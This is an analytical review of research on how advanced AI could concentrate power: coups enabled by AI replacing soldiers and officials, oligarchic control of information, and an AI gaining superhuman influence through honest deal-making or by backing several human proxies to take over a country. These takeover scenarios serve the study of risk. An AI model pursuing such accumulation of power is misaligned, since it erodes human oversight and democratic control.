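In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, warn that senior people in an AI project or a government could keep superhuman capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. These capabilities include persuasion, weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The plotters might never need to win over the public, because AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation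 rulers have always depended on. The danger could therefore be real even if mass persuasion by AI turned out to be weak. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several stakeholders and governments to buy from several independent suppliers. Both measures would also make it easier for rival persuaders to keep up.

Later work by their colleague Hadshar gives more weight to gradual change. *Extreme power concentration* lists persuasion with surveillance and control as technologies that could help small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule. An interview with Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, includes a scenario without a coup. Elections continue, but a few oligarchs shape the information environment and people's ideological commitments, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Since prosperity explains much of why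 voters go along, it is hard to say how much persuasion would add. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* also includes unequal access to AI-powered analysis, which could leave one group better informed than everyone else even if it persuaded nobody.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone. The easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. He arranged exchanges that gave senators seats they valued more, and he gained influence each time, although many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI could search for such deals among far more people. Everyone who accepted would benefit, even though they might all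 prefer that the AI not become so powerful. One person's refusal would hardly slow it down.

Warnings about manipulation would do little against this kind of persuasion, since the AI's claims would be true. Binder thinks competition might limit it, because rival AIs would have to offer people better terms. But a small advantage could also grow, because the AI with the best deals would gain more money and information to find other deals.

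However, the Senate is a favorable setting for such trades, because each senator had something valuable to exchange and the others could see how each of them voted. An ordinary voter has one vote, and the secret ballot keeps anyone from checking how they used it. Honest deal-making would therefore probably give an AI more influence over politicians, donors and editors than over the public directly. This indirect route may be more important, because public opinion has sometimes moved furthest when elites agreed, and an AI that could bring party leaders to agree would create that consensus.

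*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a skeptical friend's view that societies adapt. The friend sees power as mostly an efficient market, where people notice new tactics and push back, whereas software can be hacked suddenly. The essay answers that some individuals have taken over whole countries, so a superhuman AI should be able to do so through human proxies. These examples overstate the odds of success, because many others with similar ambitions failed, but an AI that backed several proxies would need only one to succeed.

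There is also some historical support for the skeptics. The Nazis, for example, gained control of German radio only after Hitler became chancellor. A company with the leading AI assistant, by contrast, would control the channel but have no police or courts, and a government that felt threatened could regulate the company or seize it.
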